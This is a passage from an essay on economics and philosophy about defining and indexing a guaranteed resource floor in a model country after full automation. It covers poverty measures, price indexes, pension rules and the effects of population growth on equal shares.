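A family with an undernourished child but no other hardship on the list scores 1/6, so it does not count as poor. If it also has no electricity, cooks with wood and walks an hour for water, its score rises to 1/6 + 3/18 = 1/3, and it counts as poor.

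In 108 countries, 1.2 billion of 6.3 billion people, or 18.9%, live in such households. That is 51.5 million more than in the previous update, and UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) calls it the first increase since the index began. *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) reports that 971 million people in the same countries live on less than $3 a day. A household can therefore have an income above that line and still lack several basic things, perhaps because the nearest school or water pipe is too far away for money to help.

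The method's great advantage after the transition is that price changes cannot distort it, because it records directly whether a family has things such as clean water. But the present indicators set far too low a standard for a rich country. A family of five living in one structurally sound rented room with a shared toilet might have a deprivation score of only 1/18. Officials in the model country would have to choose new indicators, such as security against eviction, prompt medical care and the use of an AI system.

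Anyone who uses the index to define a guarantee should also drop its one-third cut-off. The cut-off makes sense for finding people who suffer several hardships at once, but in a guarantee it would let a government claim it had kept its promise to a family with a hungry child because the family had other necessities, such as electricity.

### Decent living and the energy it takes

Engineers and energy researchers have tried to measure "enough" in physical terms. Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min proposed a list of "decent living standards", the material things people need for well-being wherever they live. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues set quantities for a similar list and calculated the energy required. Their calculation allows each person about 15 square metres of living space at a comfortable temperature, at least 2,000 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of water a day, and four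 kilograms of new clothes a year. It also covers travel, schools, hospitals, a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household.

The calculation includes the energy people use directly, for example to heat a room, and the energy it takes to make things such as bricks and buses. The average for 2050, using very efficient technology, comes to 15.3 billion joules per person per year. Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, this is

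$$\frac{15.3 \times 10^{9}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}} \approx 485 \text{ watts}$$

This is less than a third of what the average person in the world uses now, and at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost about $210 a year. Capturing 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would provide 1.25 million watts per person, about 2,600 times as much.

That sum is so small partly because most of what people spend on a meal or a hospital stay today pays for other people's work. Once machines do the work, energy, materials and land should make up more of the cost, so a physical list may be a better guide to the price of a floor after the transition than it is now. The list is also the only one of these methods that would carry over easily to a digital mind, which needs electricity but not food.

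The quantities would soon be out of date. If everyone came to depend on a personal AI system that drew 500 watts around the clock, the energy requirement would more than double. A calculation in joules also leaves out the main problem with housing, because heating 15 square metres takes about as much energy in a remote village as in a city centre, even though rent in the city centre may be twenty times higher.

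### Adam Smith's linen shirt

A purely physical list also leaves out things people need only because of how others live. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observes that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in his day, a respectable day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Smith therefore counts something as a necessity if custom makes it indecent for respectable people, "even of the lowest order", to be without it. These customs varied by country. Leather shoes were a necessity for both sexes in England, only for men in Scotland, and for neither sex in France.

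Sen uses this example to explain how need can be both absolute and relative. People in every century need to be able to appear in public without shame, but the goods that satisfy this need change. The streaming subscription in the British budget is a minor modern example. A smartphone is a more serious one in a city where clinics and landlords communicate only through apps, because someone without a phone there is worse off than a person in 1980 who had never heard of smartphones.

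Smith's phrase about the "lowest order" limits how far these needs can grow. A labourer is ashamed to lack something that other poor people have, so a rich family's yacht does not make yachts a necessity. In the model country, a few owners with $54 million a year would raise the cost of a decent life only if their habits spread, or if clinics and schools started to assume that everyone lived as they do. But custom can also lower the standard, since few people would be ashamed of a meagre floor if nearly everyone lived on it. That is a good reason to keep some physical minimum in the definition.

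### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Factories can make a linen shirt for everyone, and then nobody is ashamed of lacking one. Other goods stop serving their purpose, or run out, when everybody tries to have them. Suppose a lakeshore has room for 10,000 houses and 100,000 families want to live there. If every family receives another $20,000 a year, they bid more for the same houses and 90,000 families still live somewhere else, so no cash threshold can guarantee everyone a house by the lake.

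A government can still meet part of the need by defining it as access to a place. A public path around the shore lets everyone enjoy the lake. A fast train puts more homes within half an hour of the city, and taller buildings fit more people near the centre. A floor can therefore reasonably include a home within reach of friends, relatives and a hospital, but not one in the most sought-after street.

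Status is harder to supply, because half the population will always rank below the median in anything people compare. The economist Fred Hirsch illustrated this in 1976 with a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A floor can at least avoid lowering people's status. If everyone receives it, collecting it doesn't mark anyone as a failure, the way a special queue or a card that only poor people carry does.

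### Goods that do not exist yet

A threshold set in 2026 cannot include a treatment that someone invents in 2036. Suppose doctors in the model country develop one that adds twenty healthy years to life, costs $20,000 a year and suits 60 million people. Providing it would cost $1.2 trillion a year, which is a fifth of the country's output before the transition but only 2% afterwards.

If officials had permanently fixed the floor as a sum of money, people who had nothing else would have to go without a new treatment that the sum didn't cover. A list of essentials that people review can add new goods. The British groups, for instance, have counted home internet access as essential for every kind of household since 2014, though hardly anyone had it a generation earlier. Waiting until most people have something works well enough for internet access, because much of the harm of not having it comes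 from other people having it. It is a bad rule for medicine, because a person who dies for lack of a treatment loses just as much if nobody else has received it. A treatment should therefore join the list once it works and the country can afford to provide it.

Whether people can afford a new drug depends on its price, which may have little to do with the cost of making it. If a $20,000 treatment costs $500 to produce and the rest goes to the patent holder, the government might do better to buy the patent than to raise everyone's cash payment.

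### The model country's basket

All of these methods need someone's judgement to produce a number, but a budget standard shows where the judgements are. Here is a budget standard for the model country before the transition, in the prices of the time. A reader can dispute its total line by line, unlike the thresholds of $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, which were simply assumed in the earlier example.

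| Item (model country, invented figures) | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|
| Food | $3,000 |
| Medical and dental care | $2,000 |
| Transport | $1,500 |
| Social life, culture and holidays | $1,200 |
| Energy and water | $1,000 |
| Clothing and household goods | $800 |
| Phone, internet and AI services | $500 |
| All goods and services | $10,000 |
| Housing | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$15,000** |

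The total is about $41 a day, slightly above the range of poverty lines in today's richest countries and eleven times the World Bank's extreme poverty line. Providing it to all 100 million people would cost $1.5 trillion a year, a quarter of annual output before the transition. Like the British budgets, this amount is meant for people in reasonably good health and includes no supplement for disability.

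The housing figure depends on how many people share a room. A room rents for $6,000 a year. In the basket, two thirds of people have their own room and the other third share in pairs at $3,000 each, so the average is $5,000 per person. Someone else drawing up the basket might reasonably choose differently on this or another item.

| Change to the basket (invented figures) | New total per person | Change in national cost |
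|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a room to themselves | $16,000 | +$100 billion |
| Everyone has a self-contained flat at $12,000 a year | $22,000 | +$700 billion |
| No allowance for social life, culture and holidays | $13,800 | −$120 billion |
| No travel to work, which saves $900 | $14,100 | −$90 billion |

Giving each person a home of their own adds $7,000 to the total, more than food, medical care and transport combined. Decisions about holidays and streaming subscriptions could change it by a few hundred dollars. Anyone judging a proposed floor should therefore look first at how many people its designers expect to share a home, especially if housing is about to become ten times more expensive.

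## Adjusting the floor as prices and output change

Once goods become ten times cheaper and housing ten times dearer, the model country's $15,000 basket costs $51,000.

| Model country basket (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Housing | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$15,000** | **$51,000** |

Someone who still received $15,000 could pay for less than a third of it, so the floor needs an indexing rule. Many governments raise pensions in line with a national price index, but in the model country that rule produces a floor of only $16,350.

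### How a price index works

A price index combines the price changes of many products into one number. In the simplest version, statisticians weight each product by its share of household spending at the start:

$$I = \sum_i w_i \frac{p_{i,1}}{p_{i,0}}$$

Here *w* is the share of spending on product *i*, and the two *p*'s are its prices after and before. Suppose households in the model country spend 90% of their money on goods and services and 10% on housing. Then

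$$I = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.09$$

The index rises by 9%, which takes the floor from $15,000 to $16,350. After spending $1,000 on goods, a person has $15,350 left for housing, but the housing in the basket costs $50,000.

The statisticians' index correctly describes average spending, but housing takes up a third of the basket. With the basket's own weights, the index would be 3.4 and the floor $51,000. National weights also depend on dollars spent, so a household that spends $1 million counts as much as fifty households that spend $20,000 each. The difference in weights matters whenever a necessity becomes more expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that American consumers paid 4.6% more for electricity than a year earlier, partly because of data centres, and poorer households usually spend a larger share of their income on power.

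Official price indexes can give the same product very different weights. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) compares two American indexes that exclude food and energy. The consumer price index uses a household survey and gives software and accessories a weight of 0.035%. The personal consumption expenditures index uses sales reported by businesses and gives them 1.2%, about 34 times as much. Between November 2025 and March 2026, prices in this category rose at an annual rate of 73%, after falling by about 5% a year for decades. This added 0.66 percentage points to inflation in the personal consumption expenditures index, but would have added less than 0.03 with the weight from the consumer price index.

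### When people change what they buy

People buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, so weights from before a large price change soon go out of date. Suppose households in the model country end up with about eleven times as many goods and the same amount of housing. They then spend half their money on each. An index that uses these later quantities compares what the new purchases cost at new and old prices:

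$$I = \frac{1}{0.5/0.1 + 0.5/10} \approx 0.20$$

By this measure, prices have fallen by 80%, and the floor drops to $2,970. Economists often use the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two results. Here it gives a fall of 54% and a floor of about $6,970.

All three calculations use the same prices. The usual argument for updating the weights is that people can protect themselves by switching to cheaper products. They can replace beef with chicken, but they can't replace a bedroom with cheap shirts, so the more sophisticated index is much worse than the crude one for a person on the floor.

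### New and improved products

Changes in quality also make the floor harder to adjust, as AI services show. Statisticians often use matched models, following the price of the same product from month to month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses this method and finds that AI prices per token fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Its hedonic index, which estimates how prices depend on quality and compares them at constant quality, fell by about 40% a year, though the uncertainty is large. The results differ because better models arrive at roughly the price of the models they surpass, which the matched-model method does not count as a price fall. Zhu's data do not establish a similar fall in the price of a completed task.

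Adjusting for quality can also remove almost all of a measured price increase. Barbarino and colleagues remove the effect of flash drives, which belong in one index but not the other, and assume that a quarter of recent gains on AI benchmarks reached consumer software. These adjustments reduce the 73% increase to 22%, or to 1% if half of the gains reached consumers. The economists acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what consumers get from software.

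Even a perfect quality adjustment could set a resource floor too low. Suppose an AI subscription costs $200 a year, and a much better model replaces it at the same price. An index that treats this as a 40% price cut would take $80 off the floor, but the subscriber would still owe $200 because the subscription can't be bought in part. Officials should therefore use the price of the cheapest product that meets the need. This also deals with companies that add AI features and charge more, because the price in the basket rises only if the cheaper version disappears.

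New products cause a similar problem because they have no earlier price to compare with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it. Leaving out such gains does little harm to a floor, because nobody needs money for a free service. New necessities that people must pay for matter more, and regular reviews can add them to the basket.

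### Baumol's cost disease

In almost every growing economy, some prices rise because output per worker grows more slowly in some industries than in others. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained this effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in a 1960s study of the performing arts. A string quartet needs four players and takes as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories make far more per worker.

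Suppose a factory worker makes ten chairs a day and earns $100, so the labour in each chair costs $10. A barber gives ten haircuts a day and also earns $100. Better machines then allow the factory worker to make 100 chairs a day, and the factory's daily wage rises to $1,000. The labour in each chair still costs $10. But barbers would leave for the factory unless they could also earn $1,000, so a haircut now costs $100, even though barbers still give ten a day.

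People on the new wage can afford as many haircuts as before and ten times as many chairs. Cost disease hurts people whose incomes do not rise with productivity. A floor of $50 a day once bought five haircuts and now covers half the price of one.

Growiec and colleagues expect the same effect under partial automation, so nursing and childcare could become more expensive while nearly everything else became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti attribute most of automation's benefit to replacing slowly improving humans with rapidly improving machines, which leaves the tasks humans still do as the expensive ones.

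Full automation would end the competition for workers, but prices would still diverge. In the model country, housing becomes more expensive because nobody can make more well-located land. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, adds that inventors may keep introducing products that improve more slowly than older ones. Spending would then shift toward those products even if machines made everything.

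### Five indexing rules

A government could leave the floor fixed in money, or raise it in line with prices, wages, output or capital income. Before the transition, $15,000 equals 25% of output per head and 62.5% of owners' income per head. The table keeps these percentages fixed for the rules that depend on them.

| Rule (model country, invented figures) | Floor after the transition | Share of the $51,000 basket it buys | Cost as a share of output |
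|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed money | $15,000 | 29% | 2.5% |
| National price index | $16,350 | 32% | 2.7% |
| Wage income per head | $12,500 | 25% | 2.1% |
| Output per head | $150,000 | 294% | 25% |
| Capital income per head | $356,250 | 699% | 59% |

The first three rules leave people unable to afford the basket in a country that could easily pay for it. The output rule gives them almost three times the basket's price. Someone who thinks the floor should only provide enough would consider that too much, but someone who thinks everyone owns a share of what the country produces would not. The capital rule pays even more because owners' income per head grows almost 24-fold.

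The next table shows who bears each risk by changing one thing at a time from the pre-transition position, with prices constant.

| Rule | Boom: output doubles | Crash: output halves | Labour share falls from 60% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed money | $15,000; recipients miss the gain | $15,000; taxpayers pay half of output instead of a quarter | $15,000; owners must replace lost taxes on wages |
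| Prices | $15,000; recipients miss the gain | $15,000; taxpayers bear the loss | $15,000; owners must replace lost taxes on wages |
| Wages | $30,000; recipients gain | $7,500; recipients bear the loss | $1,250; recipients lose almost everything |
| Output | $30,000; recipients gain | $7,500; recipients share the loss | $15,000; owners must replace lost taxes on wages |
| Capital income | $30,000; recipients gain | $7,500; recipients bear the loss | $35,625; owners pay much more |

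If prices rise, recipients can buy less under the fixed-money rule, while taxpayers fund larger payments under the price rule. A stock market crash that cuts profits more than output would hurt recipients most under the capital rule.

Wage indexing needs a careful definition, because "average wage" can mean wage income per person, including those who have lost their jobs, or pay per worker. Total wages in the model country fall from $3.6 trillion to $3 trillion, so wage income per person falls by a sixth, and a floor that follows it falls from $15,000 to $12,500. But suppose 60 million people worked before the transition and only 5 million afterwards. The average worker's pay then rises from $60,000 to $600,000, and a floor that follows it rises to $150,000. A floor tied to pay per worker would also fall for everyone else if those 5 million workers took a pay cut.

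The definition of output also matters if a government uses real output, which statisticians adjust for prices. In the model country, output rises tenfold in money. Dividing by the first price index makes this a ninefold rise, and dividing by the second makes it a fiftyfold one. Trammell shows that the problem is not only one of measurement. Economists calculate real growth by weighting the growth in each product's quantity by its share of spending. In his example, an economy produces only food, which grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People are better off, but measured growth falls towards 1% as they spend a larger share of their money on music. Trammell gives about even odds that real growth never exceeds ten times its present rate.

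Estimates for AI show how large quality adjustments can be. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, finds that the quality-adjusted output of the AI economy grew by more than 2,500% in each of 2024 and 2025. A floor set at a fixed share of nominal output avoids disputes over these adjustments, because officials can calculate it without a price index.

### What pension rules show

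US Social Security adjusts pensions for both wages and prices. To calculate a new pension, officials scale up a worker's past earnings by the growth of the national average wage. After that, the pension rises with consumer prices but does not fall if they do. New pensioners therefore share in rising wages, while existing ones keep their purchasing power.

The arrangement works less well when wages fall. The American average wage fell by 1.5% in 2009, which made the formula slightly less generous for people who turned 62 in 2011. In the model country, someone who began receiving the floor before the transition would get $16,350 afterwards, while a newcomer would start at $12,500.

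Britain's triple lock raises the state pension each year by the highest of price growth, earnings growth and 2.5%. According to *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates* (McFadden, 2026), pensions will rise by 3.9% in April 2027, in line with earnings, while most other benefits will rise by 3.5%, in line with prices.

Choosing the highest figure every year has a cumulative effect, which Bell (2026), in *The Future of the Triple Lock*, describes as a ratchet. Suppose prices rise by 6% and wages by 1% in one year, then the reverse happens the next year. Prices and wages have each risen by 7.1% over the two years, but the pension has risen by 12.4%. The cost depends on how often this happens. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates, as quoted by interactive investor, that the lock could add between £5 billion and £40 billion a year to spending by 2050.

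The British government plans to change the rule in 2030. The pension will then follow only inflation or 2.5%, according to *Savings from triple lock pension reform to take over a decade* (Alencar and Grice, 2026). Bell himself calls the Thatcher-era policy of indexing pensions only to prices a recipe for rising pensioner poverty, because pensioners fell behind workers.

Neither version would protect people in the model country. If the transition takes twenty years and the price index and wages each change at a steady rate, the 2.5% minimum is the highest figure every year. The floor therefore reaches about $24,600, less than half the price of the basket.

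Other proposals also assume that wages will keep growing. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) recommends a target share of median full-time earnings, with payments protected against inflation until earnings recover. If earnings never recover, payments would only keep up with prices. The Intergenerational Foundation prefers to raise payments by the average of price and earnings growth. Applying that average once to the whole transition, with earnings measured as wage income per head, would cut the floor to about $14,400.

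### Why the tax has to grow too

A rule that raises the floor does not raise the money to pay for it. Growiec and colleagues show what happens if a government ties a basic income to total income without a new tax. With a single tax rate, their result is simple. Let *Y* be output, τ the tax rate, *D* households' income after taxes and payments, and *u* the fraction of *D* that the government pays out as basic income. Then

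$$D = (1-\tau)Y + uD \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{1-\tau}{1-u}\,Y$$

If the tax rate is 40% and *u* is 25%, households end up with 80% of output. Half of the tax revenue goes back to them, so the effective tax rate falls to 20% and the government has only the other half of the revenue for everything else. If *u* is 50%, the formula gives households 120% of output, which is impossible. The government would have to raise taxes, borrow, or let inflation reduce what the payment buys.

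Tying the payment to the capital stock lowers the effective tax on capital in the same way. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income funded by a capital tax must follow capital income to keep reducing inequality. Basic capital follows capital income without a separate rule.

Whether a tax can fund the floor depends on its source as well as its rate. Before the transition, the model country could pay for the $15,000 floor with a 42% tax on wages. Afterward, the output rule raises the cost from $1.5 trillion to $15 trillion, while total wages fall to $3 trillion. Even a 100% tax on wages would fall $12 trillion short, but a 26% tax on owners' income would cover the full cost.

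### A repriced basket with a share of output

A better rule would calculate two amounts and pay the larger. One is the current price of the basket, *B*. The other is a fixed share *s* of output per head:

$$\text{floor} = \max\left(B,\; s\,\frac{Y}{N}\right)$$

The basket protects people from rising rents, and the share of output gives them part of the gains from growth. The table uses a share of 10%.

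| Model country (invented figures) | Basket | 10% of output per head | Floor | Annual cost | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | $15,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 | $1.5 trillion | 25% |
| After the transition | $51,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6 trillion | 10% |
| The same prices, but output only trebles | $51,000 | $18,000 | $51,000 | $5.1 trillion | 28% |

Because the rule compares amounts instead of annual growth rates, it has no ratchet effect. After the transition, the floor would cost half of the country's resource rent. If output only tripled, taxpayers would bear the risk of expensive housing, and the floor would take more than a quarter of output.

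The main danger is that raising the floor pushes up rents, which then requires raising the floor again. If rents rise by 50 cents for every extra dollar people receive, an initial $1,000 increase leads to another $500, then $250, until the floor is $2,000 higher. If landlords took all of each increase, the floor would never stop rising. Taxing land rent would return much of the money to the treasury, but only more or better-located homes would stop people bidding against each other.

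Officials would also need to reprice the basket often. Britain's April 2027 benefit rates use prices from September 2026, which will be nineteen months old by April 2028. If rents in the model country rose steadily to ten times their starting level over twenty years, they would climb about 20% in nineteen months. Nesta, a British innovation charity, proposes that an independent statutory body run the pension rule, as one already does for the minimum wage. A similar body could reprice the basket every few months, which would make it harder for ministers to delay an expensive increase.

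No formula can guarantee the whole basket in a severe enough crash. If output fell to $15,000 per person at the original prices, the basket would take everything the country produced. Food, medical care, energy, water and housing alone would cost $11,000 per person, or 73% of output. The law should therefore specify in advance which items the government must protect first.

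## Population growth, migration and longer lives

Every payment so far assumes that the model country keeps its 100 million people. An equal share *s* is the pool *P* divided by the number of entitled people *N*. If the pool grows at a rate *g* each year and the population at a rate *n*, then

$$s = \frac{P}{N}, \qquad \frac{s_{\text{next year}}}{s_{\text{this year}}} = \frac{1+g}{1+n}$$

The share keeps its value only if the pool grows at least as fast as the population. If resource rent stays at $12 trillion, the $120,000 share falls to $60,000 when the population doubles and to $40,000 when it triples. The share drops below the $51,000 basket once the population passes 235 million. That takes 86 years if the population grows by 1% a year, and 43 years at 2%.

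Rent would probably rise, because more people would compete for the same land. Suppose that doubling the population raises all rents by half. The pool grows to $18 trillion and the share is $90,000, but housing costs also rise by half, which raises the cost of the basket to $76,000. People have $14,000 left after paying for it, compared with $69,000 before the population doubled.

When machines do the work, extra people mostly add to *N*, whereas in an economy that needs workers they also add to output. A floor set at the price of the basket does not shrink for each person as the population grows, but its total cost rises. If output stays at $60 trillion and the basket at $51,000, the floor takes 8.5% of output for 100 million people and 17% for 200 million. Births and migration change *N* slowly, but software minds with a right to a share could raise it overnight by copying themselves.

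### Is the population likely to grow?

The world's population is unlikely to double on current trends. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that it will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly by 2100. At that peak, a fixed global pool of resources would provide about a fifth less per person than in 2024. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and a population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run.

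Some countries face much faster dilution. The United Nations projects that the populations of nine countries, including Niger, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, will double between 2024 and 2054. That is about 2.3% growth a year, so each country's national pool would also have to double within those thirty years to keep each person's share constant.

Other demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking sooner. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement level. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reports that their model projects the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056 (*新研究*, "New study", 2026).

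Population projections diverge widely over longer periods. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) projects about 4.2 billion people in 2300 in its central scenario, and from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion in others. A fixed pool would provide about twice as much per person as in 2024 in the central scenario, eight times as much at 1 billion, and just over half as much at 15 billion. A government therefore can't safely promise a fixed sum for centuries based on a population forecast.

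The floor might change the number of births. If children received the same amount as adults, a couple in the model country would gain $120,000 a year for each child. Evidence from much smaller payments suggests that cash raises fertility somewhat. Between 1988 and 1997, Quebec paid families up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third or later child. Kevin Milligan estimated that fertility rose by 12% among women who qualified for some payment and by 25% among those who qualified for the full amount. Spain paid €2,500 per birth from 2007 to 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová found that births rose by 3% when the payment began and fell by 6% when it ended.

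Some parents may have had children earlier without having more of them. Even a lasting 25% increase would raise a country's fertility rate from 1.6 children per woman to only 2.0, which is below replacement level. But no country has tried a permanent payment close to $120,000 a year, and parents without jobs would have more time. A government worried about the incentive could give parents enough for the child's needs and keep the rest in trust until the child grows up.

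### Who should provide a newborn's share?

If everyone has a claim to an equal share, someone has to give something up when a child is born. The simplest rule spreads the loss across the whole population. In the model country, one extra birth costs each inhabitant about a tenth of a cent a year, which adds up to the child's $120,000.

Some egalitarians think parents should provide a new child's share of resources. Eric Rakowski argues in *Equal Justice* (1991) that people who choose to have a child should not reduce what others receive. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) imagine two people who share natural resources worth 60 units, with each entitled to 30. If one of them uses up 20 of his units, he cannot demand half of the remaining 40, because he was entitled to an equal share only at the start. They think that if he instead deliberately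 creates a third person, the newcomer should get his 30 units, the other person should keep 30, and he should have nothing.

If the third person had arrived through natural forces, each of the three would have had a right to 20. So the argument depends on holding parents responsible for their choice. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, describes this as a duty parents owe to other people to ensure that their child's claims do not disadvantage them.

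This rule would be very harsh if a government applied it to every birth. A couple with $240,000 a year in the model country would hand over half of it for their first child and the rest for their second, though two children only replace their parents. But Steiner and Vallentyne also hold that whatever people own when they die returns to the common pool. If newcomers receive these resources, births don't reduce anyone's share unless they outnumber deaths, so there seems to be nothing to charge parents for when the population isn't growing.

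Casal and Andrew Williams reach a similar conclusion from Dworkin's theory of equal resources. They argue that parents whose children benefit everyone need not have a right to a subsidy, even though parents whose children burden everyone may owe a tax. A comparison with gardening makes this plausible. Someone who plants a beautiful front garden has no right to charge passers-by, but someone who drains the village well to water it owes the neighbours something.

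In *Children as negative externalities?*, Olsaretti rejects several arguments for making parents pay the full cost of raising children. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti points out that under a universal pension system, all old people benefit from the next generation's work, whether or not they raised children. If society shares the benefits of children, fairness to parents may require it to share the costs too.

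That argument is strong today, but full automation would weaken it. Wages make up only 5% of output in the model country, so pensions there would depend far more on machines and natural resources than on other people's children. Children would still benefit others as friends, artists or carers, but it is hard to say what a childless person should pay for that. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, notes that political theorists have asked who should share the costs but not how much they should contribute.

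Another defence of sharing does not depend on children's economic value. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) suggests that each generation may have a collective duty to raise the next. Parents would then be contributing to a common task even if their child left everyone else with fewer resources. This argument is more persuasive when a population is shrinking than when it doubles every thirty years.

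The most practical objection to charging parents concerns those who are poor. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, finds it unacceptable to charge parents the full cost of a child's claims when an unequal society has disadvantaged them. The charge would also hurt the child, who lives on the same household budget. Steiner and Vallentyne protect the child's share by requiring everyone else to provide it if the parents cannot, but that does not help a child whose parents can no longer pay the rent after being charged.

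A resource floor limits what parents can owe, since they cannot give up part of a minimum without falling below it. If each parent receives a share of $120,000 a year and each person's basket costs $51,000, a couple has $138,000 to spare, enough for two more baskets ($102,000) but not three ($153,000). If their shares only just covered their own baskets, they could not pay for any more. A government could reasonably ask rich parents of large families to accept less above the floor, but it should fund each child's basket from the shared pool.

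### What earlier generations must leave

People born later also have a claim against those who used the land and minerals before them. Locke's proviso can apply across generations, but it would miss some obvious wrongs if it limited only ownership. Steiner and Vallentyne describe someone who claims no property but destroys natural resources on a massive scale. They conclude that the proviso must limit use as well as ownership.

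Steiner and Vallentyne divide resources equally among individuals rather than among generations. Suppose ten people live first and twenty live after them. Gosseries tentatively suggests that each generation may use half of the resources. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that each of the thirty people may use a thirtieth, so the first ten may use only a third. If the generations overlap, the older people have to give up part of their holdings during their lifetimes. With resources worth 90 units, each of the first ten may hold 9 units at first, but only 3 once the other twenty arrive.

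Gosseries also interprets Locke's proviso differently for natural losses. Suppose one person lives now, another will live much later, and there are 100 units of oil. The planet is cooling through no fault of either, and both think the cold is exactly as bad as losing 100 units of oil. On Gosseries's interpretation, the proviso covers only the effects of people's own actions. The first person did not cause the cooling, so she may burn half the oil. According to Steiner and Vallentyne, Gosseries recognises that this position is implausible. They interpret the proviso more broadly and think she must leave all the oil, because both people are entitled to equally valuable bundles of natural resources.

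Their view seems fairer to the later person, but it makes the proviso much more demanding. If natural erosion destroyed a tenth of the model country's land, the present inhabitants would have to compensate people not yet born.

People may use more than their share of one resource if they leave something else of equal value, such as improved land or a factory. Steiner and Vallentyne add that the replacement counts only to the extent that others can use it. This condition matters a great deal in an automated economy, because a generation that digs up the country's copper to build robots, then leaves all the robots to a few heirs, has not compensated everyone else's children.

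Steiner and Vallentyne reject any duty to save so that later people can be richer. They guess that people born in the future will have opportunities at least as good as today's, thanks to inherited knowledge and technology, but they call this speculation. They also leave open whether people who do not exist yet can have rights. If only beings able to make choices have rights, someone born in 2200 has no claim against anyone who dies before then.

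A government can avoid some of these disputes by paying the floor from income and preserving the assets that produce it. Steiner and Vallentyne assume a finite number of people in their arithmetic. If generations continued forever, each person's equal share of a fixed stock of copper would be zero. But land can yield rent every year, and a fund like Alaska's can turn the money from copper into a lasting income.

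### Late births and very long lives

A government can share a pool over time in three simple ways. It can pay everyone alive each year, give each person a single grant at birth, or issue a fixed number of shares that people pass on to their heirs. The first two keep creating claims for newcomers, while under the third a newcomer has only what somebody leaves them.

A birth grant has to last a lifetime. If money earns a return of *r* after inflation, paying for a $51,000 basket every year for *T* years requires

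$$G = 51{,}000 \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-T}}{r}$$

At a 3% return, a grant that funds $51,000 of spending a year must be about $1.54 million to last 80 years and $1.70 million to last 300 years. The longer life costs only 10% more because most of the income comes from returns, not from spending the grant itself. With no return, the grants would have to be $4.1 million and $15.3 million. Even at 3%, a person who received the 80-year grant and spent $51,000 a year would have nothing for the last 220 years of a 300-year life.

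If shares are inheritable, children's incomes depend on the size of their families. Suppose the government issues 100 million shares, each paying $120,000 a year. The only child of a couple with one share each eventually inherits both and receives $240,000 a year. If the couple has four children, each inherits half a share, worth $60,000 a year. If those children marry people in the same position and also have four children, each grandchild gets $30,000 a year, well below the price of the basket.

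The table compares the designs for someone born after the population has doubled and for someone who lives for 300 years. Each column changes only one thing and holds rent and prices constant.

| Design (invented figures) | Born after the population has doubled | Lives for 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to everyone alive | $60,000 a year, like everyone else | $120,000 a year for life, if few others live as long |
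| $1.54 million grant at birth, with a 3% return | The same grant, if the pool can still pay for it | Runs out after 80 years |
| Fixed shares that people inherit | Whatever relatives leave, possibly nothing | $120,000 a year for life |

Long lives would make inheritance especially unfair to the young. If parents live to 300 and have a child at 30, the child may wait 270 years for a share. Of the three, only an annual payment to everyone alive works as a floor without further rules, because it starts at birth and continues until death.

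A yearly floor also gives long-lived people much more in total. At $120,000 a year, someone who lives for 80 years receives $9.6 million, and someone who lives for 300 years receives $36 million. In a footnote, Steiner and Vallentyne say they are inclined to give everyone equally valuable opportunities over a whole life, however long it is. If everyone's lifetime total were $9.6 million, someone who lives for 300 years would receive $32,000 a year, too little for the basket. A sufficientarian would usually keep paying, because people still need food and a home at 200, although Crisp might say that they have already had enough.

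If everyone lives 300 years, the annual payment also shrinks. A population of constant size equals the number of births each year multiplied by the average lifespan. At an average lifespan of 80 years, the model country's 100 million people have 1.25 million births a year. If births stay at that level and the average lifespan rises to 300 years, the population eventually reaches 375 million and the equal share falls to $32,000.

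The equal share would decline slowly. If the treatment works for everyone already alive and nobody dies early, there are no deaths for 220 years. The population grows by 1.25 million a year, so the share covers the basket for the first 108 years.

Falling birth rates could prevent the problem altogether. The model country currently has 37.5 million births every thirty years. If each thirty-year period, starting with the next, had a quarter fewer births than the one before, future births would total 112.5 million. Even if nobody ever died, the population would stay below 213 million and the equal share would remain above $56,000.

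### Newcomers from abroad

A migrant adds one person to *N*, just as a baby does. If a million people move to the model country, the equal share falls from $120,000 to about $118,800. Olsaretti observes that philosophers rarely ask whether a state's right to exclude migrants is consistent with the common view that citizens must share the cost of new members added by birth.

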